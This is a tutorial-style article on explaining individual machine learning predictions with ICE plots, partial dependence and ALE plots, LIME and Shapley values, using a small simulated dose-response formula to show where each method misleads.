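# Explaining single predictions with ICE plots, LIME and Shapley values, and the limits of these methods

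## What a local explanation is and which question it answers

A local explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. The model can be any rule learned from data that turns inputs into outputs, such as a short formula, a few hundred decision trees or a neural network. A prediction is the model's output for a given input, and can be a forecast, a credit score or the label on a photograph. A feature is a piece of the input that the explanation treats as a unit. It is usually a column in a table, but it may be a word in a text or a patch of neighbouring pixels in an image.

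Many local explanations are feature attributions, which are short lists of features with a number beside each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. A doctor sees the prediction along with the symptoms that influenced it. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor knows enough about flu to judge whether those are sensible grounds.

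### Why anyone wants one

One reason to explain a single prediction is to debug the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out examples right, a score that would have seemed good enough to deploy it. But the explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

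A local explanation can also help someone decide whether to act on a prediction. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) note that doctors have been reluctant to use machine learning even where it often outperforms them. They attribute much of the popularity in medicine of naive Bayes, an old and simple method, to the reasons it gives with its predictions. A single local explanation bears mainly on whether to trust one prediction enough to act on it, which is a different question from whether to trust the model enough to deploy it.

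Organisations sometimes owe people an explanation for a decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, mention loans, graduate admissions and job interviews, and cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. They argue that, however courts interpret the article, the developer cannot simply invent the explanation. It has to be based on the model and the case at hand, and ideally someone could check or contest it. This standard is stricter than the one for debugging, because an engineer who gets a misleading explanation can generate more, while a rejected applicant probably gets only one.

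*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) adds another motive, which is learning about the world from the patterns a model has found. This use needs care because the explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, tried out their plots on simulated data from a formula with three inputs. With medical labels added purely for illustration, it reads:

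predicted improvement = 0.2 × age − 5 × dose + 10 × dose (the last term only if the marker is at least 0)

The marker stands for some blood measurement. All three features range from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. A dose of 0 is the standard dose, so a negative dose is less than standard. The features are also independent, meaning that a patient's age doesn't help predict the dose or the marker. This assumption keeps the example simple. In a real hospital, age and dose would probably be related, and such dependence between features causes much of the trouble with Shapley values.

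Goldstein and colleagues added random noise and trained a model on 1,000 simulated records. Using the formula itself as the model is simpler, because we can then check any explanation against the model's true behaviour. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. We can understand a one-line formula without LIME, so it is a fair test of LIME's explanations.

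Patient A has age 0.5, dose 0.6 and marker 0.4. The prediction for A is 0.1 − 3 + 6 = 3.1. Patient B is the same except for a dose of 0, and the prediction for B is 0.1. The average prediction over all possible patients is 0.

The formula contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If a patient's marker is at least 0, the two dose terms combine to +5 × dose, so a higher dose raises the prediction. If the marker is below 0, only the −5 × dose term remains, so a higher dose lowers the prediction. Age does not interact with any other feature.

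### Local against global, and methods that never open the model

The local statement "more drug, higher prediction" is true for Patient A but false for a patient with a marker of −0.4. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. For a single feature, the usual global tool is the partial dependence plot, which shows how the prediction changes with that feature on average across all cases. Half the patients here have a marker below 0, so the rises and falls cancel and the plot for dose is flat. Goldstein and colleagues got a nearly flat plot from their trained model, and they call it "plainly wrong" to draw the natural conclusion that the feature has no meaningful link to the prediction.

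Local explanations avoid this failure, but an explanation for Patient A may not hold for the next patient. A feature that matters a great deal across the whole population may not matter in a small part of it.

Explanation methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Model-specific methods read its internals, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a decision tree. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. It feeds the model altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and records how the output changes. Patient B, for example, is a perturbation of Patient A with the dose set to 0. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives largely practical reasons for this approach. A team can replace its model without retraining the people who read the explanations, and it can compare very different models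 in the same terms. Carrillo and colleagues note that model-agnostic methods can be slow on complex models and that their answers vary somewhat with the sample of perturbations.

ICE plots, LIME and the general form of Shapley values are model-agnostic. Lundberg and Lee also offer faster versions of Shapley values for particular types of model.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest of these ideas, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). His paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives the value from three axioms that only one solution satisfies. Partial dependence plots came from statistics. Friedman (2001) introduced them in *Greedy function approximation* to show what large collections of decision trees had learned. He also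 suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases to check how far the average curve could be trusted. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley's value to single predictions, with features as the players. Goldstein and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2013, made the curves for individual cases the main display and named them individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, followed in 2016. A year later Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and Shapley values both explain a prediction as a sum with one number per feature, and presented SHAP, a framework and software for applying Shapley values to model predictions.

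### Three questions that look like one

The shared template is mathematically useful, but it can hide differences in what the numbers mean. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) suggest treating explanations as statistics of a complicated function, each of which should be tied to a question someone has. For example, the mean and median of the same salaries can both be correct, but they answer different questions. ICE, LIME and Shapley values also answer different questions.

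An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case would change if one feature varied and all the others stayed fixed. For Patient A, the prediction rises in a straight line from −4.9 at the lowest dose to 5.1 at the highest. The curve for the marker is a step, with a prediction of −2.9 for marker values below 0 and 3.1 for values of 0 or more.

**Which features does the model respond to near this case?** LIME fits a simple surrogate model to perturbations around the case and reports the surrogate's weights. These weights depend on how large a neighbourhood the perturbations cover. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that attribution methods tend to leave unstated. If the perturbations stay so close to Patient A that the marker never drops below 0, the model in that region is just 0.2 × age + 5 × dose,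 and the marker gets no weight. It starts to get some when the neighbourhood is wide enough to include marker values below 0.

Shapley values show how the gap between one prediction and the average prediction divides among the features. Each feature's share is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which features could be added. Patient A's prediction is 3.1 and the average is 0, so the gap is 3.1. Age gets 0.1 of it. The remaining 3 points come from dose and marker together, so each gets 1.5.

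The table sets the answers side by side, with LIME confined to the close neighbourhood just described.

| Patient and feature | If it changed (ICE) | Near this case (LIME) | Share of the gap (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, age | rises 0.2 per unit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, dose | rises 5 per unit | 5 | 1.5 |
| A, marker | jumps by 6 at 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, age | rises 0.2 per unit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, dose | rises 5 per unit | 5 | 0 |
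| B, marker | flat | 0 | 0 |

Patient B's dose has a Shapley value of 0, yet raising the dose from 0 to 0.2 would raise the prediction from 0.1 to 1.1, a large change for this model. The Shapley value is 0 because Patient B is on the standard dose, where both dose terms are 0 whatever the marker is, so dose accounts for none of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that dose makes no difference for Patient B.

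A feature can also contribute to a prediction even when changing it alone would have no effect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one side is 1. Changing either side alone still gives 1, so a method that varies one feature at a time assigns no importance to either. But someone who knows neither value would put the chance of a 1 at three quarters. The Shapley calculation splits the remaining quarter equally, giving an eighth to each side.

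All three questions are about the prediction. Probing the model cannot establish whether Patient A would actually recover faster on a higher dose, because that is a question about cause and effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

Experts confuse the questions too. The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes LIME as addressing "the same patient-level question as SHAP", namely why this patient received this prediction. It correctly notes that LIME's weights do not add up to the difference from the baseline, which is expected because LIME is not designed to divide that difference.

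Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine tried to judge feature importance from ICE curves, typically by looking for the steepest one. Four used the size and sign of a SHAP value to predict how changing the feature would affect the score, and one of them reasoned that features with negative contributions must be too low and should be increased. This reasoning can fail, as in the dose model. If Patient A's marker is −0.4, the prediction falls to −2.9 and the Shapley value for dose is −1.5. Raising the dose to 0.8 because that value is negative would lower the prediction further, to −3.9.

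The same researchers followed their nine interviews with an online study of 316 people. Participants who got only an explanation and a brief note on what it shows answered 49% of the test questions correctly for SHAP values and 40% for ICE curves. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell" because the explanation did not contain the information needed.

Xuan and colleagues may be too generous in counting ICE curves as sufficient for working out what an applicant could change to reach a target score. Their interviewees did this by adding up the effects of several changes, which works only if the features do not interact. Patient A's dose curve drops by 6 if the dose goes from 0.6 to −0.6, and the marker curve drops by 6 if the marker goes from 0.4 to −0.4. Subtracting both drops from Patient A's original prediction of 3.1 gives −8.9, but the formula still gives 3.1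 when both features change.

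## Drawing and reading an ICE plot

An ICE curve plots the model's predictions for one case as one feature moves through a grid of values and the case's other features stay fixed. A line joins the predictions. For Patient A's dose, a grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives predictions of −4.9, −2.4, 0.1, 2.6 and 5.1. These lie on the line 0.1 + 5 × dose, where the 0.1 comes from Patient A's age.

An ICE plot puts the curves of many cases on the same axes. Averaging the curves at each grid value gives the partial dependence plot, which usually goes on top as a thicker line. Goldstein and colleagues use every value of the feature in the data as the grid, so a plot for 1,000 patients takes a million predictions. A grid of about 20 values takes only about 20,000 and is often good enough.

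The dose model is an example of how the average can hide the individual curves. Patient C has age −0.5 and marker −0.4, so the prediction for C is −0.1 − 5 × dose.

| | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Patient C | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all possible patients, the slopes of 5 and −5 cancel in the same way, so the partial dependence on dose is flat. A real sample would rarely split exactly in half. If 520 of 1,000 patients had a marker of at least 0, the average curve would have a slope of 0.2, the same as the slope for age. Someone who looked only at partial dependence would conclude that dose and age matter equally.

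Patients A and B have the same dose curve but different actual doses. To show such differences, Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, though the dots have other uses too.

### Parallel and crossing curves

If a feature doesn't interact with any other, the model's prediction is the sum of a part that depends only on that feature and a part that depends only on the others. Changing the other features then moves the curve up or down without altering its shape. For example, the age curves in the dose model are parallel lines with a slope of 0.2, so the partial dependence plot describes all of them correctly.

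The dose curves cross, and so do the marker curves, which reveals interactions. Patient A's marker curve jumps up at 0, the curve for a patient of the same age with a dose of −0.6 drops from 3.1 to −2.9, and Patient B's is flat. Any difference in shape shows an interaction, even if the curves don't cross.

Differences in shape are hard to see when the curves start at very different heights. A centred ICE plot removes the differences in height by subtracting each case's prediction at a chosen anchor value:

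centred curve at value v = prediction with the feature at v − prediction with the feature at the anchor

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value as the anchor. With the anchor at dose −1, Patient A's curve becomes 5 × (dose + 1) and rises from 0 to 10, while Patient C's falls from 0 to −10. Age no longer affects the curves, so those of 1,000 patients fall on two lines. However, the plot no longer shows the actual predictions.

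A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the prediction is g(feature) + h(other features), the slope is g′(feature) for every case, and the plot is a single line. The plot for age is a single line at 0.2, the plot for dose has two lines, at 5 and −5, and the slopes for the marker are 0 except at the jump. When Goldstein and colleagues plotted the slopes for the model they had trained on simulated data, the marker slopes varied mainly at marker values between −0.025 and 0.025, so the plot located the threshold quite precisely. They smooth the curves before measuring slopes. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* calls the derivative plot slow to compute and "rather impractical".

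None of these plots shows which other feature is involved in the interaction. To look for it, we can colour each curve by the case's value of a second feature. Colouring the dose curves by marker gives all the rising lines one colour and all the falling lines the other, while colouring them by age mixes the colours in both groups. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a model of house prices in Boston, where the average effect of housing age was nearly flat. In areas where homes had more rooms than the median, older housing went with higher predicted prices, and elsewhere with lower ones.

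This search takes trial and error and becomes laborious with dozens of features. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, note that ordinary ICE lines make it hard to tell which other variables are involved. Even a clear pattern doesn't show what form the interaction takes. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem, in which the curves show that the average has hidden something but don't show the structure of the model that produced them.

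### A treatment that seems to make no difference

Goldstein and colleagues also applied ICE plots to a clinical trial for depression. They trained a model on the 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, to predict each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks. Lower scores mean less depression. Besides the treatment, the model used 37 features, such as age, income and previous medication.

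Treatment has only two values here, so each ICE curve is a line between two points. Its rise or fall is the predicted effect of giving that patient paroxetine rather than cognitive therapy. The average line was flat, and a standard linear analysis had also found no significant difference between the treatments, but the individual lines crossed. The predicted effects ranged from −3 to +3 points, a spread equal to almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

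Assigning treatments on this basis would be premature. Each patient received only one of the two treatments, so one end of every line is a prediction for the treatment they did not receive. The model accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores among the patients it was trained on, which is weak evidence of how well it would predict scores for new patients. A flexible model with 38 inputs and 156 patients can also easily find differences that are just noise. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives the same warning about ICE plots in general, and adds overfitting and limitations of the data as possible causes of apparent differences between patients.

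Goldstein and colleagues propose a line-up test to check for this. It asks whether a viewer can tell the real plot from plots of data that contain no interaction:

1. Fit a model that forces the feature's effect to be the same for everyone, and record its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors, or randomly flip their signs, and add them back to that model's predictions. This makes an artificial dataset with similar noise but no interaction with the feature.
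3. Train the original type of model on the artificial data and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real plot among them.
5. Ask a viewer to pick the plot that looks different.

A viewer who is guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5% level. The viewer mustn't have seen the real plot beforehand, which in practice rules out the analyst who drew it.

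The depression plot stood out clearly, but a second test was less convincing. Goldstein and colleagues checked whether the effect of pH depended on other features in a neural network that predicted tasters' ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The real plot was among the most extreme, but they admit that it would be easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones. They see only modest evidence of an interaction.

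An ICE curve that fails the test can still be a correct explanation of the model. If a hospital uses the model, a patient's prediction depends on whatever interactions the model has learned, including spurious ones. The test helps people find out whether the pattern also exists among patients.

### Crowded plots and features without an order

ICE curves vary one feature at a time because varying two would require a surface for each case, and overlapping surfaces are unreadable. Curves also become unreadable when there are thousands of them. According to *SpICE* (2023), the h2o software package addresses this by drawing only ten curves, chosen by the deciles of the outcome, but this oversimplifies the plot. *SpICE* suggests drawing a stratified sample of curves with transparent lines instead.

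Crowding matters less when the aim is to explain one prediction. Goldstein and colleagues suggest taking a single new case and drawing one curve for each feature, to see how sensitive the prediction is to each. The curves of other cases are then useful mainly as background.

A more basic limit is that the horizontal axis needs an order, as dose has, unless the feature has only two values, as treatment does. Types of chest pain have no natural order, yet *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* includes them in an ICE plot and describes a "sharp risk increase between types 3 and 4" for some patients. The predictions for the two types do differ, but the shape of the curve depends on how someone numbered the types, so separate points would be safer than a line.

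Words are even harder to vary. We can delete a word or substitute others one by one and compare the predictions, but words have no meaningful order to sweep through, so ICE plots are of little use for text.

### Curves that run through empty space

An ICE curve can also pass through combinations of feature values that never occur. Goldstein and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which the outcome is 10 times the square of the first feature, plus 1 if the second feature is at least 0, plus a little noise. Both features range from −1 to 1 but are never both positive, so a quarter of the space is empty. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 1,000 of these cases.

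For cases with a positive second feature, all the dots lie where the first feature is negative. The curves still continue to the right, rising roughly with the square of the first feature. This happens to match the formula, but the forest had no data there to learn it from. Another type of model might have continued the curves differently, and without the dots a reader couldn't tell which part of each curve is based on data.

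The wine model had the same problem. For many wines with low alcohol content, the predicted rating fell as pH increased and then rose. The data contained no low-alcohol wines with pH values in the range where the prediction rose. Goldstein and colleagues think the model probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

Dots help, but a curve can still be reliable away from its dot, because other cases may have similar combinations of feature values. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) draws each curve as a solid line only where the data are dense. This requires estimating which values are plausible given the case's other features, which was easy in a simulation with a known distribution but is much harder with real data. The paper also warns against averaging only the solid parts. Different cases would contribute to different stretches of the average,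 so the line could rise simply because the mix of cases had changed. Shapley calculations can also feed the model unrealistic inputs, because they too can combine feature values that rarely occur together.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, offers a remedy for the average curve. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot divides the feature's range into short intervals, typically with about the same number of cases in each. For each case, the method computes how much the prediction changes between the lower and upper ends of the case's own interval, with the other features left alone. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

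ALE at value v = sum, over the intervals up to v, of the average of (prediction at upper end − prediction at lower end) − a constant

The constant gives the curve a mean of 0. Each case stays within its own interval, so the model rarely has to predict for a combination of feature values unlike those in the data.

Apley tested this on 200 simulated cases with two almost equal features. The outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. For a decision tree trained on these data, the partial dependence plots were badly off at low values because they averaged in predictions for combinations of feature values that no case had. The ALE plots came close to the true straight line for the first feature and the true curve for the second. Repeating the comparison with neural networks on 50 simulated datasets gave a similar result.

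A simpler way to stay within the data is to take each value of the feature and average the predictions of the cases that have roughly that value. But when two features rise together, the plot for one also includes the effect of the other. ALE avoids this by taking the difference between two predictions for the same case. In Apley's example, the square of the second feature appears in both predictions, so it cancels.

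ALE plots also take little compute, since they need two predictions per case however fine the intervals are. On census data for 30,162 people, an ALE plot took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence plot about 9 minutes. The two plots were nearly identical, so dependence between features doesn't always distort a partial dependence plot.

ALE solves the problem of empty space, but it still averages effects across cases, so it doesn't show individual ones. In the dose model, each interval contains equal numbers of patients with slopes of 5 and −5, so the ALE plot for dose is as flat as the partial dependence plot.

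An ALE plot can even have a shape that matches no patient's curve. Suppose doctors tend to give higher doses to patients with a marker of at least 0, who then make up 80% of the patients above the standard dose and 20% of those below it. The average slope is 3 above the standard dose and −3 below it, so the ALE plot is a V, even though every patient's own dose curve is a straight line. The V correctly describes the average effect of small changes in dose among the patients who actually get each dose, but not how any one patient's prediction changes across the full range of doses. Apley cautions against interpreting a feature's effect by itself when it interacts strongly with other features. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, make a similar point about strongly correlated features and recommend plotting both together.

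### Grouping the curves

More recent methods offer a compromise between one average curve and a thousand separate ones. Britton's *VINE* (2019) clusters ICE curves with similar shapes and then tries to describe each cluster simply. It also measures how well a program can predict from the plots alone. On two of three datasets, a case's own ICE curves did barely better than partial dependence plots, and *VINE* suggests that extrapolation may be the cause. The clustered curves did better than ICE curves on two of the three, perhaps because averaging reduced some of the instability.

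*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) argues that the clusters can be hard to describe and may still mix different shapes. Its method instead splits the cases with a decision tree, choosing at each step the feature and cut-off that make the centred curves within each group most alike. The splits also identify the interacting feature, which colouring the curves reveals only by trial and error. In the dose model, a split at marker 0 would leave one group with a slope of 5 and another with a slope of −5.

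They tried it on a slightly harder formula, in which two other features changed the slope of the plotted one. The tree split first on the stronger of the two and then on the weaker, and together the splits removed 97.5% of the variation in shape. They removed less on real data, leaving about a third of the variation within the groups for a model of survival on the Titanic. The model's average curve fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. Within the groups, the predicted chances of men in the middle and lower classes dropped steeply between childhood and their twenties, while those of women in the higher classes stayed high at every age.

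*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out two drawbacks of *REPID*. The method usually produces different regions for each feature, and it inherits the extrapolation problem because it starts from ICE curves. The paper proposes regions that apply to several features at once and also work with other kinds of effect plot.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) bring many of these methods into one framework. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, they measured disagreement by how far the ICE curves were from the average curve of their region. One split left 30% of the original disagreement, two levels of splits left 12%, and three levels left 4%. Much of the disagreement came from the difference between working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

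*GRANITE* works best when effects change abruptly, as they do in the dose model. Suppose 5 × dose × marker replaced the two dose terms, so that the slope changed gradually with the marker. The average slope for patients with a marker of at least 0 would be 2.5. Patient A's slope would be fairly close, at 2, but a patient with a marker of 0.05 would have a slope of only 0.25.

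## Fitting a LIME explanation

Unlike ICE plots, LIME works well with text because it gives each feature only two states, present and absent. It makes many copies of the case with some features absent, records the model's prediction for each copy and fits the surrogate model to the results.

### The objective and the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate with the lowest score on this formula:

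score = sum, over the samples, of closeness × (model's prediction − surrogate's prediction)² + complexity penalty

The samples are the altered copies of the case. A sample counts for less the further it is from the original:

closeness = exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × width²))

An unaltered copy has a closeness of 1, a sample one width away has 0.61, and a sample three widths away has 0.01. The width therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood.

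The surrogate could be a small decision tree, with its depth as the measure of complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates instead. There is no penalty for up to K features with non-zero weights, and an infinite penalty for more. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of features that a person can understand, all of them present. These need not be the model's own inputs. A text classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers, but the features are still words.
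2. Make a sample by switching some features off at random.
3. Convert the sample back into the form the model takes, and record the prediction. For a classifier this is the probability of one class, so each class gets its own explanation.
4. Compute the sample's closeness to the case.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually thousands of times.
6. Choose K features with the lasso, a kind of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Loosening the penalty lets features in until there are K.
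7. Fit the final weights by least squares on those K features alone, without the lasso's penalty, which would shrink them.

The lasso is a shortcut, since finding the best ten words in a text of 60 different words would otherwise mean comparing about 75 billion sets. Querying the model takes most of the computing time. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

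### Text, images and tables

LIME's public software handles the three kinds of data differently. These are its default settings:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is | a distinct word | a patch of similar neighbouring pixels | a column |
| Absent means | every occurrence deleted | patch filled with its average colour | value drawn from a different quarter of the data |
| Chance of absence | varies from sample to sample | 1/2 | 3/4 |
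| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

For text, the LIME software first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks which ones. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that a sample's weight in the fit depends only on the fraction of words deleted. At the default kernel width, the weight is about 0.5 when half the words are deleted and 0.02 when 90% are, so texts with few deletions dominate the fit.

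Image samples are rarely close to the original. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default sampler, which removes each patch independently with probability 1/2. An image with 60 patches typically loses about 30 in a sample and almost never fewer than 15. The explanation therefore describes how the model responds to images that are about half blank, which may differ from its response to small changes in the original.

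For a numerical column, the software splits the values into four bins with equal numbers of cases, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. A feature counts as present if the sample's value falls in the same bin as the case's value. The weight for Patient A's dose is therefore the effect of having a dose above 0.5, rather than the effect of one more unit of dose. The sampler fills each column independently of the others, so, like an ICE curve, it can produce patients who could not exist.

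### The width of the neighbourhood

The dose model shows how much the width matters. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose the surrogate uses the raw values of age, dose and marker, without bins. Suppose also that the fit gives equal weight to every possible patient whose three values all lie within a certain distance of Patient A's, and no weight to anyone else. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

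| Distance | Age | Dose | Marker | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| up to 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| up to 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| up to 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The surrogate matches the model perfectly in the narrowest neighbourhood, where the marker never drops below 0. In the widest neighbourhood, which contains all possible patients, the rising and falling dose effects cancel, as they do in the partial dependence plot. The marker's weight goes from 0 to 3.5 and back to 0 as the neighbourhood widens.

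Each of the four rows gives the best linear fit for its neighbourhood. The low R² of the last two is a good reason to reject them, but R² alone isn't enough to choose a neighbourhood. The perfect fit in the first row leaves out the marker, even though a marker below 0 would reverse the effect of the dose.

The software's default width for tabular data is closer to the bottom row. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, and a sample's squared distance from the case is the number of features on which the two fall in different bins. A sample that differs in every feature therefore has a closeness of exp(−1/1.5), or 0.51, however many features there are. The typical sample differs in three quarters of them and has a closeness of about 0.6. When all the samples have nearly the same weight, the fit hardly differs from one with no closeness term.

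With evenly spread data and plenty of samples, the default settings give dose and marker a weight of about 0.3 each for Patient A. The surrogate predicts about 0.5 for this patient, whereas the model predicts 3.1. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that nothing about the patient affected the prediction much.

Shrinking the width causes other problems when there are bins. At very small widths, samples that differ from the case in any bin have almost no influence on the regression, so the software's mild penalty on large weights pulls all the weights towards zero. At widths between these and the large default, the weights can be erratic. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory for these reasons, although it makes the explanation barely local.

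### What theory shows about the weights

Garreau and his co-authors worked out the values that LIME's weights approach as the number of samples grows. Reassuringly, they found that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau tried LIME on a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to those three words and weights near zero to the rest.

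*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the earliest of these papers, covers linear models and a variant of LIME that uses bins but measures distance on the raw values. In this setting, each feature's weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative, the slope of the prediction when only that feature changes. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width. For a model equal to 10 times one feature minus 10 times another, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second weight was zero.

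The bins cause this because a weight compares samples inside the case's bin with samples outside it. The closeness term moves the centre of the samples from the average of the data towards the case, and the width determines how far. If the centre lands in the middle of the bin, the feature has the same average inside and outside, so the weight is zero however steep the slope. The weight changes sign as the width passes this value.

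The default software measures distance by counting bins, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that for linear models the width then has no effect:

weight = slope × (average value in the case's bin − average value in the other bins)

When LIME was applied to a non-linear model of wine quality, one feature's weight also changed sign as the kernel width varied. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. Someone who relies on the sign of a weight should at least refit the surrogate at several widths.

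Slopes can also help predict LIME explanations of complicated models, but less exactly. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME for images with integrated gradients, a method that averages a network's slopes along a path from the blanked image to the original. They took each method's top five patches and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for one with 24 million parameters, where chance would give about 0.05.

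Two more effects are specific to tabular data. First, cases that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two patients like Patient A but with doses of 0.55 and 0.95 would share an explanation, although their predictions are 2.85 and 4.85. Second, the model's behavior far from a case can affect that case's explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on data with a single bump and explained cases far from it, where the predictions were flat. If a case shared a bin with the bump along one feature, that feature still got a large weight.

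### Choosing the number of samples and the bins

More samples bring the weights closer to their theoretical values and reduce the variation between repeated runs. The number of samples required by the proofs rises steeply as features are added and as the kernel width shrinks. A default of 5,000 samples may be ample for a table with ten columns but too small for a long document.

The number of bins can matter as much as the width. For a patient with an age of 0.1 in the dose model, the formula for linear effects gives age a weight of 0.07 with four bins. With five bins, the weight is zero because the patient falls in the middle bin and the other bins balance around it. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

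The weight for age also depends on how the software handles bin edges. Patient A's age of 0.5 lies exactly on an edge, so the weight is 0.07 if the software assigns that age to the lower bin and 0.2 if it assigns it to the upper one.

People also often bin numbers before the data reach the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tests how this affects LIME and SHAP. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then left the forest unchanged and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. There were six versions, with three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 predictions each time and compared the change in the weight for age with the change from rerunning the method.

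LIME's weight for age changed by more than this variation between reruns in only two of the six versions, both with three bins, while SHAP's value for age did so in all six. The order of the features barely changed with either method, and the top three were usually the same.

LIME's results varied more between runs to begin with, which makes a real change harder to detect, so the experiment does not show that LIME is more robust. Patel also suggests that a straight line fitted across several bins may smooth out the steps that binning creates. A change in the explanation is not necessarily an error, because the forest received different inputs and its predicted class changed for up to 5.8% of people. The experiment covers one dataset, one binned feature and one type of model.

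Patel had to switch off LIME's own binning for the main comparison, because it would have binned age in the unaltered data too. Without it, the surrogates had a median R² of 0.545, and a fifth had an R² below 0.5. Switching it back on raised the median to about 0.62, so the surrogates fit the model better, but their weights then describe the effect of being in a bin instead of a slope.

### Dividing an image into patches

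How to divide an image into patches is also a choice, and theory predicts that it affects the weights. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spreads over several patches, the detector outputs 1 only when all of them are present. With four patches, each one makes a difference only if the other three are present, which has a probability of 1/8. Each therefore gets a weight of about 1/8, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

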